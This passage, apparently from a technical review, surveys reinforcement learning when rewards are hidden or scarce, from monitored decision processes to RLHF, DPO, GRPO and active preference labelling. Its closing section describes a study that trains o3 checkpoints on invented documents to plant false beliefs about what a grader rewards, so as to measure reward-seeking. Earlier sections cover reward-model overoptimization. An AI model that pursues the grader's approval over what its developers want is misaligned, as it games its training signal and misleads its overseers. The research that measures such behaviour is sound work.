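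$$5 + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{9}\left(1-(1-\rho)^j\right).$$

This is 7.25 when ρ = 1, as under full observation. It is about 7.00 when ρ = 0.5 and 5.49 when ρ = 0.05. In a very long run, the learner needs 1/ρ visits on average to see its first reward and loses 1/4 on each visit, so its regret is 1/(4ρ). The regret is 0.25 for a perfect sensor and 5 for one that works 5% of the time.

### What to do with a missing reward

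A learner that updates its estimates after every step needs a rule for steps where it sees ⊥. Treating ⊥ as zero can make it prefer a much worse plan. Parisi and colleagues give an example with three places, A, B and C, where the learner can ask to see any reward without penalty. A round trip between B and C gives a reward of −1 one way and 1 the other, for a total of 0. A round trip between A and B gives −10 one way and 2 the other, for a total of −8. A learner that counts unseen rewards as zero can ask only on the leg that gives 2 and conclude that travelling between A and B is better.

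They compared five rules in a 3×3 grid with a goal worth 1. In the Simple version, the learner can pay 0.2 to see the current reward. The Penalty version adds cells that cost 10. In the Button version, the learner has to press a button to turn the monitor on or off, and pays 0.2 for each step while it is on. In all three, the best policy uses no monitoring, apart from switching the monitor off in the Button version if it starts on. The learners used Q-learning for 10,000 steps, and each rule led to the same policy in all 100 runs:

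| Rule for missing rewards | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | Suboptimal | Suboptimal | Suboptimal |
| Skip the update | Suboptimal | Suboptimal | Suboptimal |
| Store separate values for the two kinds of reward and maximize their sum | Optimal | Optimal | Suboptimal |
| Store separate values, and choose the environment action first | Optimal | Optimal | Suboptimal |
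| Fill in the average reward seen for that state and action | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

The learner that counted missing rewards as zero walked through the penalty cells unmonitored and gave up some reward to see the reward at the goal. The learner that skipped updates when the reward was missing learned to navigate only while monitored, so it kept giving up reward to be monitored in the first two versions and moved at random in the third when the monitor was off.

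Learning separate environment and monitor values solved the first two versions, but the two sets of values conflicted in the third. In one corner, the environment values were highest for the safe route to the goal, while the monitor values were highest for a shortcut through the penalty cells, which would end the episode and its negative monitor rewards sooner. The sum was highest for neither route, and the learner walked into the wall.

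The last rule works because the average depends only on the environment. Once the learner has seen that a cell costs 10, it uses that figure whether or not the monitor is on. Parisi and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this rule converges to an optimal policy if the numbers of states and actions are finite, exploration continues for long enough, and three conditions hold:

- The learner can reach every combination of environment and monitor states from every other.
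- For every environment state and action, there is some situation in which the learner can see the reward.
- The monitor is truthful, so it either shows the true reward or shows nothing.

The theorem does not establish how quickly this happens. In the experiments, a learner that always saw the rewards converged up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

### Solvable and unsolvable problems

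If the second condition fails, the learner may never be able to find the best policy. Parisi and colleagues call two problems *indistinguishable* if both give the same probabilities for everything the learner can see, whatever policy it follows. A problem is *solvable* if at least one policy is optimal in every problem indistinguishable from it, and *unsolvable* otherwise.

No algorithm can find an optimal policy in every version of an unsolvable problem. The learner gets the same data in all of them, so it must output the same policy, which is suboptimal in at least one.

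A problem can be solvable under this definition even if a reward is hidden. Suppose that on the fork the learner can see L's reward but never R's. If L is worth 1, going to L is optimal whatever R is worth. If L is worth 0, going to R is optimal, since R cannot be worse. The learner still expects 7.25. Kazemipour and colleagues use a stricter rule and call a problem unsolvable if any reward is never visible.

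Adding the third endpoint M from the landslide example makes the problem unsolvable under both definitions. Suppose L is worth 0, the learner knows that M is worth 0.4, and it can never see R's reward. It should go to R if R is worth 1 and to M if R is worth 0, but it will never find out which is true.

For such cases, Parisi and colleagues propose a *minimax* objective, which chooses the policy that does best in the worst of the indistinguishable problems. The worst case here is that R is worth 0, so the learner goes to M and earns 0.4 per episode. A Bayesian learner that considered R equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 would go to R and expect 0.5. The minimax learner earns 0.1 less per episode on average, but its 0.4 is guaranteed.

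Minimax is less useful when the learner cannot see any rewards. If both endpoints on the original fork are permanently hidden, every policy earns 0 in the worst case, so minimax does not favor any of them.

### How optimism traps a learner

Even in a solvable problem, the learner may fail to look for the rewards it needs to see. An optimistic learner lowers its estimates only when it sees rewards below them, and the monitor can hide those rewards.

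In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi and colleagues illustrate this with their corridor, where the learner must press a button that gives a negative reward to see what the two coins are worth. The learner starts next to the small coin, with the same high estimate for both. It takes the nearer coin, doesn't see its value, and keeps its high estimate, so it goes back to the same coin every time. It avoids the button because pressing it seems only to lose reward. Rewards on the empty cells wouldn't help, even if they steadily pointed towards the large coin. If every step carried a penalty, the learner would have another reason to end the episode at the nearer coin.

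Their solution separates exploration from the estimated rewards. The learner counts how often it has taken each action in each combined state of the environment and monitor. It takes the least-tried pair as its target and computes

$$\beta_t = \frac{\log t}{N_t(\text{target})}$$

where t is the number of steps so far and N is the number of times it has tried the target. If β is above a threshold, the learner heads for the target. Otherwise, it follows its current best policy. With a threshold of 1, it would want about 7 visits to every pair after a thousand steps, and about 14 after a million.

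To reach its target, the learner uses a separate value function for each state-action pair. Each function estimates the discounted number of future visits to its pair, and the learner trains it on a signal that is 1 when it visits the pair and 0 otherwise. The monitor cannot hide this signal, because the learner always observes its own state and action.

If the learner can reach any target from anywhere within D steps on average, the expected fraction of its time spent exploring after t steps is below

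$$\frac{|S||A|D}{t}\left(\frac{\log t}{\bar{\beta}}+1\right)$$

where |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs and β̄ is the threshold. With 100 pairs, D = 20 and a threshold of 1, this comes to about 3% after a million steps. The fraction goes to zero while the number of visits to every pair keeps growing. Under the three conditions above, the learner therefore converges to an optimal policy.

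Parisi and colleagues tested the method in small environments with distracting coins, quicksand or a river current, and used five kinds of monitor. One hid non-zero rewards at random half the time. To see the reward under the others, the learner had to ask, press a button, find whichever of several experts was available, or perform a correct sequence of actions. They compared the method with five others over 100 runs, and it was the only one that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every environment and monitor. Optimism was the best method when rewards were always visible and moves always succeeded, but it failed even with the random monitor.

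The method also wastes effort because it tries to visit all pairs about equally often, including those whose rewards are already known. On the fork, it would keep returning to both endpoints even after finding that L was worth 1. It also needs a separate value function for every pair, which becomes impractical in large environments.

### Looking for hidden rewards and knowing when to stop

A learner that tries to observe every reward will search forever for one that is permanently hidden. Kazemipour and colleagues address this with an algorithm called Monitored MBIE-EB. It builds on an older method that learns a model of the environment and adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action. The bonus is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has tried the action, so it favours unfamiliar actions and shrinks with each try.

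In the new algorithm, the bonus for an uncertain environment reward fades only when the learner sees that reward. If the reward is never visible, the bonus keeps attracting the learner. The algorithm therefore assigns the lowest possible value to any reward the learner has never seen. But this would make the learner avoid unseen rewards from the start, including those it could see if it tried.

To solve this second problem, the algorithm uses two kinds of episode. In *optimize* episodes, it assumes the worst about unseen rewards and pursues the best return. In *observe* episodes, it ignores the size of the rewards and tries to see ones it has never seen. If it has tried an action n times in some combined state without seeing the reward, it takes

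$$1 - e^{-b/n}$$

as an upper estimate of the chance of seeing it there, where b sets how cautious the estimate is. With b = 3, this is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. The learner gradually loses interest in rewards that never appear. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows only as the logarithm of the total, so they take up a shrinking share of the run.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner's policy is within ε of the minimax optimum on all but about

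$$\frac{|S||A|H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}$$

steps, up to logarithmic factors. Here H is the maximum length of an episode and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. This was the first such bound for monitored problems, and it covers unsolvable ones too. The dependence on 1/ρ is the same as in the regret of 1/(4ρ) on the fork, and a lower bound for bandits shows that it is essentially unavoidable. The bound is far too loose to predict actual learning times. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone is ten billion.

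Monitored MBIE-EB did better than the method from *Beyond Optimism* on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five. In a grid called Bottleneck, the learner had to reach a treasure worth 1 while avoiding a snake and several permanently hidden penalties of 10. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid the hidden penalties even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time. With advance information about how the monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps on average.

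Bottleneck suits a pessimistic learner because the hidden rewards are the worst possible. Kazemipour and colleagues also describe a choice between gold bars and a hidden outcome that may be a snake or a more valuable treasure chest. Their learner takes the gold even when the hidden outcome is the chest. The result in Bottleneck is also partly due to the older method starting with random guesses about the rewards and never correcting those for the hidden states. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it, too, would eventually find the minimax policy if it started with pessimistic guesses.

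### Guessing hidden rewards from similar states

A pessimistic learner assumes that a hidden reward is the worst possible, even when it has seen many similar states. A robot that has learned to water plants in one room would not water identical plants in an unmonitored room if it assumed the worst about the result. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* studies learners that use a neural network to predict hidden rewards from the ones they have seen.

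The experiments use a robot in a 10×10 room with eight plants. Its reward is 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. There are more than 10²¹ possible states, far too many to store a separate reward for each. In the first test, the robot could view the current reward for a penalty of 0.2. With the reward network, it learned to water the plants and soon stopped viewing the reward. A robot that counted missing rewards as zero kept viewing the reward all the time, and one that skipped updates when the reward was missing viewed it whenever it watered a plant.

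In the next test, the robot could see rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, because nothing the robot can see rules out a penalty for watering plants on the right. The robot still learned to water plants on both sides and came close to the best possible policy. The network's average squared error on hidden rewards was 1.004 times its error on visible ones, so it predicted both about equally well.

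The definition of an unsolvable problem allows hidden rewards to take any values in their range. The network succeeded because the plants on both sides looked alike and had the same rewards. The researchers then added four cacti to the right half, where watering one gave a reward of −1. The network's training data included no rewards for watering cacti, and the robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants there, which the researchers call *overgeneralization*. The ratio of hidden to visible error was now above two billion.

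That ratio exaggerates how bad the predictions were. Predicting a reward of 1 when the truth is −1 gives a squared error of only 4, so an average error in that range can produce a ratio of two billion only if the error on visible rewards is almost zero. The network had learned the visible rewards almost perfectly, but its accuracy on them did not indicate that it would be wrong about the cacti.

A learner can get some warning by training several networks from different random starting points and checking where they disagree. The final test used 500 networks and a *k-of-N* rule, which draws N of them and improves the policy according to the average of the k most pessimistic. Suppose seven out of ten networks predict a reward of 1 for watering an unfamiliar plant, and three predict −1. An ordinary learner waters the plant because the average of all ten predictions is 0.4, but a 5-of-10 learner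 leaves it alone because the five lowest average −0.2.

This time, the robot could see the rewards for watering both plants and cacti in the left half. The right half also contained new kinds of plant, whose appearance was given by three numbers. The ordinary policy watered one of these 4.0 times per episode, about as often as it watered the familiar plants on that side. This plant's code, (1, 0, 0), was the opposite of the cactus code, (0, 1, 1), which may have made the policy especially likely to water it. The 5-of-10 policy watered this plant about a fifth as often and watered familiar plants more often than before. The 1-of-10 policy behaved almost identically.

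Caution reduces the harm if the new plants are like cacti, but makes the outcome worse if they need water. It also depends on the networks disagreeing. If they had all made the same mistake about the cacti, the k-of-N rule would have led to watering them too.

### Rewards that require an experiment

A learner can sometimes find out about rewards that it never receives as a number. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives the example of someone who donates to a malaria charity in another country. The donor usually doesn't see the result, but could investigate it. A reward query that carries a penalty is a simple case of such an investigation. In general, an investigation may take many steps and change what it measures.

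Kosoy starts with a case where no experiment can help. In one possible world, the first of two actions always leads to a state worth 1 and the second to a state worth 0. In the other world, the outcomes are swapped. Both states look the same, so the learner never gets evidence about which world it is in. It can't learn what to do, even though it knows the worth of each state and never suffers lasting harm from a wrong choice. The starting state is worth 1/2. If the two worlds are equally likely and γ = 0.9, every policy has an expected discounted return of 5, while an agent that knew which world it was in would get 9.5.

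The two states differ in value, but the learner could never observe any difference between them. To avoid this problem, Kosoy assigns rewards to *instrumental states*. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of everything the agent could observe from now on, for every way it might act. Two situations that the agent could not distinguish by any experiment are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward.

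An *instrumental reward function* assigns a number to each of these states. It must be continuous, so nearly identical states have nearly identical rewards, and affine, so the reward of a random mixture of two states is the weighted average of their rewards. For example, suppose a state's reward is the probability that a light comes on when the agent presses a switch. A working light is worth 1, a broken one is worth 0, and an even chance of either is worth 1/2, as required. The square of that probability would not be affine, because the working and broken lights would still be worth 1 and 0, but the mixture would be worth 1/4.

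Kosoy proves that for every instrumental reward function there is an experiment that is certain to end and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward. The experiment consists of a policy and a rule that turns the record of its run into a score. For the light, the agent presses the switch once and scores 1 if it comes on and 0 if it doesn't. A single score may be wrong, but the expected score equals the reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem allows scores between −2 and 2, so a single score can lie outside the range of possible rewards.

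The estimate concerns the state at the start of the experiment, which may no longer exist at the end. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent that values paperclips operates machinery inside a closed box. The agent can open a shutter to look inside, but doing so makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins whatever it has made. To keep any paperclips, the agent has to leave the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it learned from earlier looks.

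Rewards can also be hidden even when the learner sees the whole state. Kosoy describes a robot that has to sort balls into bins by weight. It can see which balls are gold and which are silver but doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it knows the state but not the reward. It can learn which metal is heavier by weighing some of the balls, and doesn't need to weigh every ball it sorts.

For problems like this, Kosoy proves a bound on the average regret per step. As γ approaches 1, which gives later rewards more weight, the bound shrinks roughly as the cube root of 1 − γ. When the learner sees its rewards directly, the corresponding bound shrinks roughly as the square root. If γ = 0.999999, the horizon is about a million steps and these roots are 0.01 and 0.001. Multiplying them by a million steps gives 10,000 and 1,000, the same figures as for the bandits with and without query costs. The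 hidden-reward bound also increases with the length of the experiments and the complexity of the possible reward functions.

Kosoy gets the bound from an algorithm that alternates between following the best policy for one Thompson sample, which it does for a random length of time, and running the experiment that estimates the current reward. Thompson sampling alone would not call for this experiment.

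The result assumes that the learner can recover from any mistake. It also doesn't cover rewards that depend on what happens after the agent is gone. A bodyguard robot might have to block a bullet to save someone, but if the bullet destroyed it, it couldn't check whether the person had survived.

### Replacing a hidden reward with its expected value

There is a simpler proposal for hidden rewards. Whenever the learner can't see a reward, it could substitute the reward it expects, given everything it has observed, and then run ordinary reinforcement learning. If h is the history so far, the replacement is

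$$\bar{R}(h) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h].$$

The expected total is the same as before for every policy, because averaging the conditional averages over all histories gives the original average. But regret can change, as Kosoy points out. After the replacement, the informed agent used as the benchmark still knows what it will observe, but its rewards are calculated as if it didn't know the truth.

Suppose the learner on the fork can never see either reward. The true Bayesian regret is then 2.5, because the learner gets 5 and the informed agent gets 7.5. After the replacement, each endpoint is worth 1/2 in every episode, so the informed agent also gets 5 and the measured regret is 0, although the learner has learned nothing. In Kosoy's two-world example with γ = 0.9, measured regret also falls from 4.5 to 0.

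Measured regret can also be too high. A learner that can query the current state for c = 1 expects 6.25, so its true regret is 1.25. With replaced rewards, the informed agent behaves strangely. If at least one endpoint is good, it pays for a query there, because this raises the replaced reward from 1/2 to 1, and it ends with 9. If both are worthless, it avoids asking and collects a replaced reward of 1/2 ten times, for a total of 5. Its average is

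$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 9 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 5 = 8.$$

| The fork, 10 episodes | Learner | Informed agent, true rewards | Informed agent, replaced rewards | True regret | Measured regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards never visible | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| One query at c = 1 | 6.25 | 7.5 | 8 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

By the measured figures, the learner that made a query did worse than the one that never learned anything.

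The replacement still works for choosing a policy if the learner plans for how its beliefs will change. In the second case, such a learner accounts for the fact that a query at L will move the expected reward there from 1/2 to either 0 or 1, so it still calculates that the query is worthwhile. But the replaced reward depends on the whole history, not just the current state, which can make planning require much more computation. A learner that avoids this by fixing both endpoints at 1/2 will never query, and its expected total stays at 5.

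## Using a few labels to supply a reward at every step

Most practical systems with scarce feedback estimate the missing rewards. They collect some labels, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score everything else. A learner that treats these scores as final would never collect another label, so the designers need a separate rule for collecting more.

### Labelled and unlabelled episodes

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two versions of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, where only some episodes have visible rewards. In one, labels arrive at random, as with the unreliable sensor on the fork. In the other, the agent requests them. An algorithm's cost is the number of episodes it needs plus a weight for each label:

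$$N_{\text{episodes}} + w\,N_{\text{labels}}$$

If one label costs as much as 1,000 episodes, an algorithm that needs 20,000 episodes and 50 labels costs as much as 70,000 episodes. An algorithm that needs only 5,000 episodes but a label for each costs as much as about five million episodes. Unlabelled episodes are still useful because they show the agent where its actions lead and because a reward model can estimate how well each episode went.

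*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu et al., 2016) presents an early practical algorithm for a version of this problem. The agent can see rewards in only some environments, although the same reward function applies in all of them. For example, a self-driving car might get detailed feedback on closed courses and none on public roads.

The usual approach is to train a policy where rewards are visible and hope it works elsewhere. Finn and colleagues found that training a reward model on the labels and letting the agent keep learning from the model's scores often worked better. A reward model can carry over more easily than a policy, because the goal may stay the same when the actions needed to reach it change. But it can also be wrong about unfamiliar situations, as with the cacti.

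Their own method uses the agent's past successes as demonstrations. The agent first learns a slightly random policy in the labelled environments, where the probability of a run τ is proportional to exp(R(τ)), so a run with 2 more units of reward is about seven times as likely. In the unlabelled environments, the method alternates between adjusting the reward model to score the earlier successful runs higher than the agent's current attempts and training the policy to earn higher scores. The reward model therefore learns from the places the agent now visits, without any new labels. On control tasks with images as input, this worked better than both alternatives. The method depends on the agent having learned to do the task well in the labelled environments, because its runs there serve as the demonstrations.

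### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score each one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. The agent learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the true reward function, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment (about 0.1%, according to the conference's listing of the paper). The researchers also trained complex new behaviours with about an hour of human time.

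The experiments from 2016 and 2017 are now mainly of historical interest, but the method of fitting a reward model to comparisons is still in use. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a study from Google DeepMind, use the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ for a prompt x:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

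In the *Bradley–Terry model*, a person choosing between two answers with equal rewards picks either with probability 1/2. A reward difference of 1 raises the chance of picking the higher-reward answer to 73%, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model to assign higher probability to the choices people made. If the model assigned probability p to a choice, the correction to the reward difference is proportional to 1 − p. A choice assigned a 10% probability therefore has nine times as much influence as one assigned 90%.

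Suppose a person compares L and R on the fork before the first episode and answers according to this formula. The endpoint they pick is good with probability about 0.62, so the expected total reward for always going there is 6.2 over ten episodes, before any fee, compared with 7.5 after an exact comparison.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

The formula contains only the difference between two rewards. Adding a constant, such as 5, to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, so no number of comparisons can reveal the constant. Every prompt has its own unknown constant if people only compare answers to the same prompt.

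This doesn't affect the choice among answers to the same prompt, but it matters when a system has to decide whether its best answer is good enough to send or the question should go to a human expert. Votes can split evenly between two dangerous pieces of medical advice, just as they can between two excellent ones. A reward model will still score each answer, but the comparisons don't determine whether that score should be high or low. For the same reason, a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show that the first answer is better.

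The scale of the rewards can also be uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models in which each annotator has a parameter β for how consistently they choose the better answer. If β multiplies the reward difference, doubling every reward and halving every β gives the same choice probabilities. Researchers therefore can't tell from the data whether the answers differ a lot and the annotators are careless, or the answers differ little and the annotators are careful. They have to fix one of the two scales by convention.

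A single comparison of two clips doesn't show which moment made one better, and episode totals have a similar problem. Comparing overlapping clips can narrow down which moment mattered.

### How language models get their rewards

Training a language model usually treats a prompt as the state and a complete answer as one action, which makes the problem similar to a bandit with an enormous number of arms. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes the three stages of the standard process, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers first train the model to imitate answers written by people, then fit a reward model to human comparisons, and finally use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high scores.

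Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, give the objective of the last stage as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here r_φ is the reward model, π is the language model being trained, and π_ref is a fixed earlier version of it. The KL term measures how far π's answer probabilities have moved from π_ref's. A larger λ keeps π closer to π_ref.

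A common shortcut called *direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, relative to the earlier version. The language model then contains an implicit reward,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where β now controls how closely the model stays to the earlier version. An answer that has become twice as likely has a higher implicit reward than one whose probability hasn't changed.

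For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the human with an automatic checker, which compares the final answer with a reference answer or runs the code against tests. This is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model typically makes several attempts at each problem, and the checker scores them all. In one widely used method, GRPO, the training signal for an attempt is

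$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets a signal of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

An automatic checker is close to full observation, since the learner gets a score for every answer it produces. But the score applies to the whole answer. GRPO gives every word in an attempt the same signal, so it penalizes a correct step in a failed proof as much as the mistake. The score also covers only what the checker tests, so a program can pass every test and still be unreadable.

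Human judgement is more like a scarce any-state query. People judge a small number of answers, and a reward model generalises from them to other answers. Many systems now use a language model as the judge, which makes each query cheaper but adds the model's mistakes to the labels.

### Paying for the checker's reference answers

Running a checker may take almost no effort, but someone has to write the reference answers or tests. *When Self-Belief Misleads* studies what happens when developers can get these for only some problems. One reference answer can be used to score any number of attempts at its problem, so developers choose which problems to label rather than which attempts.

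For the remaining problems, a model can treat its own most common answer as correct. In math experiments, this worked at first, but performance later collapsed. The majority answers became less accurate, and training on them made the model's later answers even less accurate. When the researchers removed the wrong majority answers from the training data, performance stayed stable.

Some of these errors do more damage than others. Suppose five of eight attempts answer 12 and three answer 15. If 12 is correct, a reference answer changes nothing. If 15 is correct, training on the majority answer rewards the wrong attempts and penalises the correct ones. If neither is correct, the true signal is zero for every attempt, and the majority answer adds a misleading one. The study measures the damage by the distance between the true and guessed signals, which is 0, 5.7 and 2.8 in the three cases. A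 reference answer is therefore most useful when the model sometimes solves the problem but usually makes the same mistake.

The learner can't calculate this distance before it has the reference answer. The proposed method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to predict it from features such as the length of the attempts and how much they agree. It keeps the majority answers that are most likely to be right, requests references for the problems where a correction should help most, and discards the rest. These were the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters:

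| Training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| References for a random 20%, majority answers for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| References for 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| References for every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

With a fifth of the references, CARE improved the largest model almost as much as ordinary training did with all of them. It fell further short on the mid-sized model. On the smallest model, CARE needed 40% of the references to match ordinary training with all of them.

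The comparison with random selection exaggerates the benefit of choosing problems well, because much of CARE's advantage comes from discarding problems with doubtful majority answers. Random selection improved when the researchers trained only on its reference answers and left out the majority answers. Even a method that chose problems using the true distances scored only 39.5 on the largest model when it kept all the remaining majority answers.

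### Choosing which answers to compare

Developers who use human comparisons face a similar choice for each pair of answers. Asghari and colleagues report the largest savings so far. They trained a language model with nine billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts. A much larger reward model, itself trained on real human feedback, compared the answers in place of a person.

In their method, the language model writes 16 answers to each prompt. A reward model with 100 small additional networks estimates the probability that a person would prefer each answer to each of the others. The method collects a preference label for the pair on which the networks disagree most, measured by the variance of their estimates. If half the networks give an answer a 90% chance of being preferred and half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16 and the pair is a good candidate, but if all of them give it 50%, the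 variance is zero and the method would not choose the pair.

In one example, the prompt was a question about whether a comment expressed a positive or negative sentiment. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", where a choice would show the learner which reading was right.

This method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match an ordinary one that used 200,000. The ordinary method collected all its comparisons from the original language model before training began, whereas the new one updated both models after every 64 prompts. Some of the reduction therefore comes from collecting comparisons of the current model's answers, which also helped when the pairs were random. Asghari and colleagues also predict that the new method would need only a million comparisons to match the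 ordinary one with a billion, a 1,000-fold reduction. This prediction extends a fitted curve to 5,000 times the largest number of comparisons in the experiment, so it is much less certain than the tenfold result.

Melikidze and colleagues found that pairs with a large difference in quality were better for training. They collected answers from 30 language models of different sizes, used another language model as the judge, and compared several rules for picking a pair. The table shows how much each rule improved a language model trained with DPO, which started from an average benchmark score of 0.506, and a separate reward model, which started from 0.290:

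| How the rule picks two answers | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The pair whose outcome is most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One likely to be the best and one likely to be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible difference | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| One from a large model and one from a small model, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

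With the two rules that select pairs likely to differ in quality, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better language model than 60,000 random ones. Training a good reward model took about 40,000 comparisons. Choosing the most uncertain pair produced a worse language model than choosing at random, and its advantage for the reward model was within the study's margin of error.

The last row shows that a language model can improve without anyone judging the answers, if one answer is reliably better than the other. But this rule produced a poor reward model and did much worse with two alternatives to DPO than with DPO itself. Always comparing the same two models probably teaches the learner to recognise their styles instead of quality.

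*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about pairs that are nearly tied, which is almost the opposite. This makes sense if the aim is to measure rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison gives p(1 − p) of statistical information about a reward difference, where p is the probability that the better answer wins. This is 0.25 for a tie and 0.045 when the difference is 3, so measuring the larger difference to the same precision takes about five and a half times as many comparisons.

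The two recommendations serve different purposes. A near-tie helps locate the boundary between better and worse answers, but its label is often nearly random. DPO trains directly on that label, so it may teach the language model an arbitrary preference. A comparison between a good answer and a bad one reveals less about the reward function but gives a clearer example to learn from.

### When random choice is just as good

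Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from choosing pairs with a selection rule instead of at random. They trained four language models with up to seven billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. Their rule first picked the prompts where the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The rule had no consistent advantage, even with GPT-5 models as judges, and each round took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

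All the answers in this study came from the language model being trained, so they may have been too similar for the choice of pair to matter much. Melikidze and colleagues used answers from 30 different models, so the pairs available to their selection rules differed more. Asghari and colleagues also used answers from a single model, but they had a separate estimate of how uncertain each comparison was. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, so their result doesn't rule out gains from a better one.

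Selection did help with one unstable model. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless using random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points on average with one judge and 12 with another. The results varied widely because only some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, average accuracy changed by less than half a point. Win rates did not improve meaningfully, so the main benefit was avoiding failed runs.

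None of these three studies collected new human judgements to test its selection rule. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests that this may matter. On control tasks with simulated choices, its active method usually matched or beat its rivals. On real choices from crowd workers, no method predicted well, and none did better with active selection than with random selection. The researchers suggest that the workers may have had different preferences, which a single reward function can't represent. If so, the choice of annotator also matters, and the statistical review describes methods that choose the annotator together with the comparison.

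### What happens as training continues

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be poor at identifying the best answer, because training favors high scores. Suppose a language model writes 16 answers whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors have the same standard deviation and are independent of quality. The highest-scoring answer will score about 2.5 above average, but half of that gain is error, so its true quality will be only about 1.25 above average.

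Reinforcement learning can make this worse by repeating the search many times. For the objective with the KL penalty, the policy with the highest score has the form

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

If the reward model overrates one answer by 1, a policy with λ = 1 gives that answer about 2.7 times the weight it should have, and a policy with λ = 0.2 gives it about 148 times. As training moves the model further from its starting point, rare answers with inflated scores can become common.

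Oh and colleagues observed a failure of this kind with a weak judge. In many runs, the judge rated the trained models' answers above the original models' more than 90% of the time, while accuracy on general benchmarks sometimes fell by more than 10 points. Stronger judges gave lower win rates and usually did less damage. A fall in benchmark accuracy doesn't by itself prove people would like the answers less, but some answers had visibly broken down.

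One remedy is to keep collecting labels as the language model changes. If the model starts giving a type of answer that the reward model scores too highly, new comparisons will include such answers and can correct the score. Labels collected only on the original model's answers may include nothing similar.

New labels don't always prevent a decline. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier methods improved for a while and then became much worse, even though they continued to collect comparisons. Lowering the learning rate delayed the decline but also limited the gains. Their solution was to add a small positive number ε to the training signal for each answer:

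$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

Without ε, an answer with a 70% chance of winning gets a signal of 0.2, and its rival gets −0.2. With ε = 0.01, they get 0.21 and −0.19, so the encouragement is slightly stronger than the discouragement. This prevented the decline in their experiments. They don't explain what caused the decline, but adding ε doesn't directly correct the reward model, so its errors may not have been the main problem.

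### Do language models learn to pursue the grader's approval?

A language model trained on scores could learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader will reward. Its behaviour is the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The earlier distinction between reward as evidence and reward as a goal also applies here, to a model whose aims nobody wrote down.

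Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving models false beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. For each test, they made two copies of a checkpoint and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and the developers another, while the other copy learned the reverse.

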